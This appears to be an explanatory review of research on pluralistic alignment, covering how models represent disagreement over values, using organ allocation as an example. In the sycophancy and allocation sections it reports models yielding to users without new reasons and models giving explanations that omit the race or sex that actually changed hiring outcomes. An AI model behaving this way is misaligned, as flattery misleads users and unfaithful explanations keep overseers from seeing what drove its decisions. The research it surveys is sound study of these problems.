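*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to train language models to represent people's disagreements about values instead of learning one approved answer. A hospital has to choose between treating the sickest patient and the one who would gain the most years of life, but a chatbot asked about the choice can explain both views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field's standard vocabulary, which distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

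### One question and three kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks who should get a donated liver. In an imaginary country, 50% of people would give it to the patient who would gain the most years of life, 30% to the sickest, and 20% to the one who has waited longest.

A model with *Overton pluralism* sets out all three views in one answer. (In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model with *steerable pluralism* adopts whichever view the user asks for. If told to put the sickest first, it argues for that and applies it consistently to new patients. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives one view at a time, each as often as people in the population hold it. If a hundred people asked it the question, about 50 would hear that years gained matter most, 30 that the sickest should come first, and 20 that waiting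 time should decide.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can represent several views. It can present the range of reasonable answers, which they suggest for advice. It can answer from a chosen perspective, which they suggest for customising a model. Or it can give each answer as often as a population does, which they suggest for simulating surveys. One model can't always do all three. For example, a model that lists several views in every answer can't match a population in which each person gives one.

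### Scoring coverage and steering

An answer's score for Overton pluralism is the share of reasonable views that it represents. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by surveying 1,208 Americans. For each of their three questions, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people by their votes, much as Polis did for Anthropic's public constitution. An answer counted as representing a group's view if the group's members gave it an average rating of at least 4.

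The software found six groups on gun control. An answer that represented only the wish for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score 0.66 on a second version of the measure, which weights each view by its share of supporters.

Across 60 questions, the eight models averaged 0.39 on the first score and 0.48 on the second, weighted score. The best answers from all eight together reached only 0.69 on the first. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models fell below the 0.52 that an answer satisfying only the largest group would have earned. These models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the pass mark was strict. For example, a group that wants tougher gun laws might give a 3 to an answer that explains their view fairly and then explains five others, and their view would count as missing.

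Covering many views is also different from being politically even-handed. Among seven models that another research team had tested for slant, readers tended to see those that represented more views as more partisan. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most views.

Researchers test steering by giving a model a perspective and checking whether its answers fit. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, steered four small open models towards 13 American groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. They compared the models' answers with each group's most common answer in Pew Research Center surveys. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked the target group's answer 29% of the time. A one-line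 instruction naming the group raised this to 30%, and the best training method raised it to 41%. Training helped every group, but not equally. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap.

A model can meet this standard while representing less than half of a group, for example by always giving the option that 45% chose when 40% chose another. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad categories can produce stereotypes.

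### Whether training narrows the spread

For distributional pluralism, researchers compare the model's shares *q* with the population's shares *p*. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If the model chose years gained 90% of the time, the sickest 8% and the longest wait 2%, its distance from the imaginary country would be ½ × (0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18) = 0.40. This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the country's.

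A language model first learns to predict text by many different writers. This favors reproducing each view about as often as it appears in the text. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people rate highly, a stage known as alignment training or post-training. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, a model gets higher ratings on average by always giving it than by giving it 60% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expected this stage to reduce the range of views in a model's answers. They compared models before and after this training with survey answers from two countries, using a related measure that is also zero for a perfect match.

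| Model | US, before | US, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every model's answers became less similar to those of both populations. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's answers became more similar, but the researchers couldn't confirm that one of the two GPT-3 versions they compared was built from the other.

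Later work mostly supports this finding. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports the same loss in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, along with a training method that repairs it. In 21 comparisons with models trained only to predict text, the method matched the target distribution more closely in ten, equally well in ten and less closely in one. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), post-training made models worse at predicting people's behaviour in almost every comparison, and the gap grew over successive generations of the Qwen models. But *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that post-training brought the open model OLMo closer to people's answers in one survey and further from them in two.

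Alignment may also replace some of the pluralism it removes with another kind. For open-ended questions, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent drop in diversity to aligned models leaving out irrelevant material and writing longer answers that combine what an unaligned model would have spread over several. On this account, training reduces distributional pluralism somewhat and increases Overton pluralism somewhat, which is a good trade for someone seeking advice but doesn't help someone simulating a survey.

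Recent commercial models still struggle to imitate individual respondents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares models' predictions with a survey in which 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. GPT-5.4-mini put only 5% of respondents in that category, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 14% and Gemini 3 Flash 28%. GPT-5.4-mini put 86% in the middle. The study also warns that making a model right about more individuals can make it less accurate about the population. If 60% of a group would say yes, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but predicts no one in the minority correctly. A model that predicts yes for a random 60% of the group matches the overall split but is right about individuals only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

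Models represent a population's views much better when asked directly how those views divide. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes such estimates as closer to human opinion than the models' own answers, which cluster on one or two options. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated the answers of European social groups with a total variation distance of only about 0.06. A pollster may therefore not need a model whose own answers vary, since she can ask for an estimate.

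A model can estimate a population's overall opinion accurately and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% favour an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two groups' views would get the overall figure of 50% right but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

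### Who decides which views are reasonable

Scoring coverage requires first deciding which views an answer should cover. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They also let developers exclude views on grounds such as safety. This gives experts, the public and developers each a say, but doesn't specify who prevails when they disagree. In a society where millions of people think women shouldn't be surgeons, that view would count as reasonable under the second test, and only the developers' power to exclude views could keep it out of an answer.

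Poole-Dayan and colleagues let their participants set the range of views, counting any view for which the software found a group that held it. But each question went to only about 60 people, so the mixed position on guns, with 5% support, would have had about three supporters, and a view held by 1% of Americans would usually have had one or none. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that met their standard for testing coverage, none of which tested it separately by country or social group.

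In practice, developers also set the range of views a model represents through what it will argue. Most of the models tested for *POW* (2025) would argue for fairly extreme left-liberal positions, but would not or could not argue for authoritarian ones, or for ones that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. A company can easily defend its model's reluctance to argue for dictatorship, but reluctance to argue for free-market liberalism, an ordinary political position, is harder to defend. These limits can change, since successive versions of Meta's Llama covered a wider range of political positions. Developers can't rely on the models to list the views themselves, because on *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints.

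A different problem with matching a population is that it reproduces the status quo. Suppose a fifth of recruiters would reject a qualified applicant because of her surname. A screening program that matched the recruiters' views perfectly would reject her one time in five. The problem with the St George's program, a crude version of this, was that it closely matched the admissions panel. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributional model will repeat common opinions even when they are harmful. They suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, but then someone must again decide which answers are reasonable.

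A measure of how far a model's expressed views are from the population's can count an improvement as a fault. If alignment training stops a model from voicing a prejudice that 20% of people hold, that distance grows. Anyone who reports that training has narrowed a model's range of views should also report which views the model no longer expresses.

### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

The chatbot's answers can match the population's views exactly without showing any user a view they don't already hold. Suppose it tells each of a hundred users in the imaginary country what they already think. Then 50 hear that years gained matter most, 30 that the sickest should come first, and 20 that waiting time should decide.

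Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of truth or balance, is how pluralism fails in practice. They say a pluralistic model should keep disagreement visible during a conversation and change its position only for a reason. They wrote 198 two-step conversations in which a user makes a claim involving values, then insists on a stronger version without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards the user in 73.2% of them, and GPT-4o in 81.4% of the 100 it received. When Sonnet 4.5 changed its position, human coders judged that it had a good reason in 18.4% of cases and had simply given in to the user in 49.1%. For GPT-4o the figures were 11.2% and 62.3%.

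Two of the study's design choices make the models look worse. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards them wasn't always a mistake, and the coders had to record unclear cases as giving in. Both models have also had several successors. Even so, such frequent shifts are hard to defend, because the users never supplied a new reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as a good reason also requires taking a position, since a coder who accepts only published research would score a conversation differently from one who also accepts personal experience.

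Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions once the user had revealed a belief. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to match a group's opinions, the models also became either more or less sycophantic on unrelated questions, depending on the group.

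*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a pluralistic training method that reduced sycophancy on four sets of personal dilemmas. In one set, each side of a quarrel gave its own account, and a sycophantic model would tell both that they had done nothing wrong. The new method produced the fewest of these responses without too often making the opposite error of blaming both sides. Covering several moral views may not by itself stop a model from agreeing with everyone, but developers can train against this tendency directly.

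### What a list of views leaves out

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) objects to an earlier step, in which designers decide what people may have views about. The people who use a street may see it as a place of memory, trade, danger or refuge. Once a designer has reduced the street to a score for "safety" or "inclusion", people can dispute the score but can no longer object that the category leaves out what matters about the street.

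Mushkani's evidence comes from three of his own urban projects. In one, participants working with 30 community organisations proposed 634 ideas about what makes a good public space. Workshops condensed these into six criteria, including comfort and accessibility, and people used the criteria to compare pairs of pictures 37,710 times. The project then trained an image generator on the majority votes, and people preferred its new pictures more often than the old ones. But majority voting discarded the different reasons why many comparisons had ended without a preference. A picture could have been unclear, its merits could have balanced out, or it could have suited some people and excluded others.

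The British liver score has a similar gap because it leaves out quality of life. Three projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Every computer system has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this where designers state the limits of the simplification, keep a record of dissent, and let the people affected challenge the categories as well as the results.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) locates the alignment problem in institutions. LaCroix uses the principal–agent problem from economics, in which one party delegates work to another that may not act in the first party's interests. Delegating to AI can fail because the objective is wrong, nobody can see what the system is doing, or the system serves some people at others' expense. Predictive policing can fail in all three ways, since arrests are a poor measure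 of crime and the residents most affected have the least power to correct the model. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

The argument is conceptual, but Amsterdam's experience supports it. Even if a model had fairly described every opinion about welfare checks, the same officials would still have made the decision, and the Participation Council would have had no power to stop the project.

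### Values with reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is how computers represent values. Most systems record preferences, which show that a person ranks one option above another but not why. If someone puts work before family, such a system records the same preference whether she is ambitious or afraid of her employer. Written principles contain more information, but the model must still interpret the words. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would record the reasons behind a choice, how values support one another, and the difference between a lasting commitment and a passing impulse.

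In the liver case, two people might both prefer a 24-year-old patient to a 66-year-old, one because she would gain more years and the other because she has had less life. But if the 24-year-old would gain only five years and a 41-year-old would gain twenty-seven, the first person would favour the 41-year-old and the second would favour the 24-year-old. A system that stored only their original rankings couldn't predict this disagreement, but one that also represented their reasons might.

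Edelman and colleagues hope to separate real values from social pressure without imposing any one idea of a good life. That will be difficult, because making that distinction often requires such an idea. A daughter who gives up a job to look after her parents may be living by her deepest commitment or yielding to her relatives, and people from different traditions will disagree about which it is.

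Edelman and colleagues also describe their approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They point to early work on models of moral reasoning based on what people could agree to, and on AI intermediaries that would help markets serve what people find meaningful. In one of their illustrations, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Knowing this would improve the assistant's advice, but a hospital would still not know how to rank that user against another patient.

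### When there is only one liver

In the imaginary country, a liver becomes available, and three patients could use it. The 41-year-old would gain the most years, the 58-year-old is the sickest, and the 52-year-old has waited longest. Overton pluralism can't decide between them, since the liver can't go to all three. Steering gives the decision to whoever writes the instruction. Matching the population becomes a lottery that gives the patients chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Those chances depend on the popularity of each principle, not the strength of each patient's claim. If a newspaper campaign made waiting time less popular, the 52-year-old's chance would fall even though nothing about her had changed.

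Current language models are more likely than people to pick the same patient every time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 choices between two kidney patients that people had already faced. The human participants went against the majority in 17.3% of their choices, while the eight models compared with them did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. People chose to flip a coin fairly often, and the models almost never did. Some models also based every choice on a single fact. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.

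Dickerson and colleagues see this certainty as a fault because it hides reasonable disagreement. They are right about models that give advice, but a hospital should treat similar patients alike. It should not pass over a patient 17% of the time because 17% of the public would choose differently. A coin flip is appropriate when two claims are about equal, but models are poor at recognising such cases. After training on 3,960 human decisions, four open models predicted people's choices much better and began to choose coin flips. But more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had hesitated.

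An allocation system can still preserve some forms of pluralism, most easily in the reasons it gives for a decision. If the 41-year-old gets the liver, the hospital can tell the 58-year-old which rule it applied, that another serious principle would have put him first, and why the health service didn't adopt that principle. The reasons given must be the ones that produced the decision. In the hiring experiments, models' written explanations didn't mention race or sex even where changing them had reversed the result, so a published formula is a safer basis for an explanation than a model's own account. A chatbot could explain the formula and the objections to it in plain language, which is a good use of Overton pluralism.

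A liver can't be taken back once surgeons have transplanted it into someone else, so the patient has to be able to appeal while still on the list. She could correct a wrong test result or argue that the score underrates her condition, as the British charities want. A rejected borrower or benefit claimant is in a better position, because a successful appeal can often still reverse the decision.

Rotating between principles requires many decisions to divide among them. Of every ten livers, five could go to the patients with the most years to gain, three to the sickest and two to those who have waited longest. Britain's separate list for people with unusual conditions already works a little like this. Each principle then affects who gets treated, though someone still has to set the shares. The health service must also fix the order in advance or draw it at random, so that nobody can choose a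 principle to suit a particular patient. Even then, a patient close to death may miss out on a liver because it was allocated by waiting time to someone who could have waited longer.

Regional variation would let people in different places live under different rules. This suits a housing programme such as Evanston's, because one city's choice doesn't reduce what another can offer. It works badly for allocating livers, because patients don't choose where they fall ill, and two regions with different rules can't easily rank their patients on one list for the same organ. If each region kept its own livers, the country would lose much of the benefit of national ranking, which accounted for most of the extra years of life in the British simulation.

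Abstention is useful only if someone else is ready to decide. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) want models to notice when values conflict, when the people affected disagree or when information is missing, and then to ask a question, decline, or pass the case to people accountable for the decision. They tested four models on 91 such cases, and only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty well, or 27.2% including partial successes. The cases were artificial and deliberately hard, but the skill would be useful in a chatbot, which can decline to take sides with little harm. A donated liver, however, lasts only hours. If the software abstains, a doctor must choose, and if the doctors can't agree in time, the liver is wasted. The hospital therefore needs to settle beforehand who takes over and which rule applies if the doctors still disagree.
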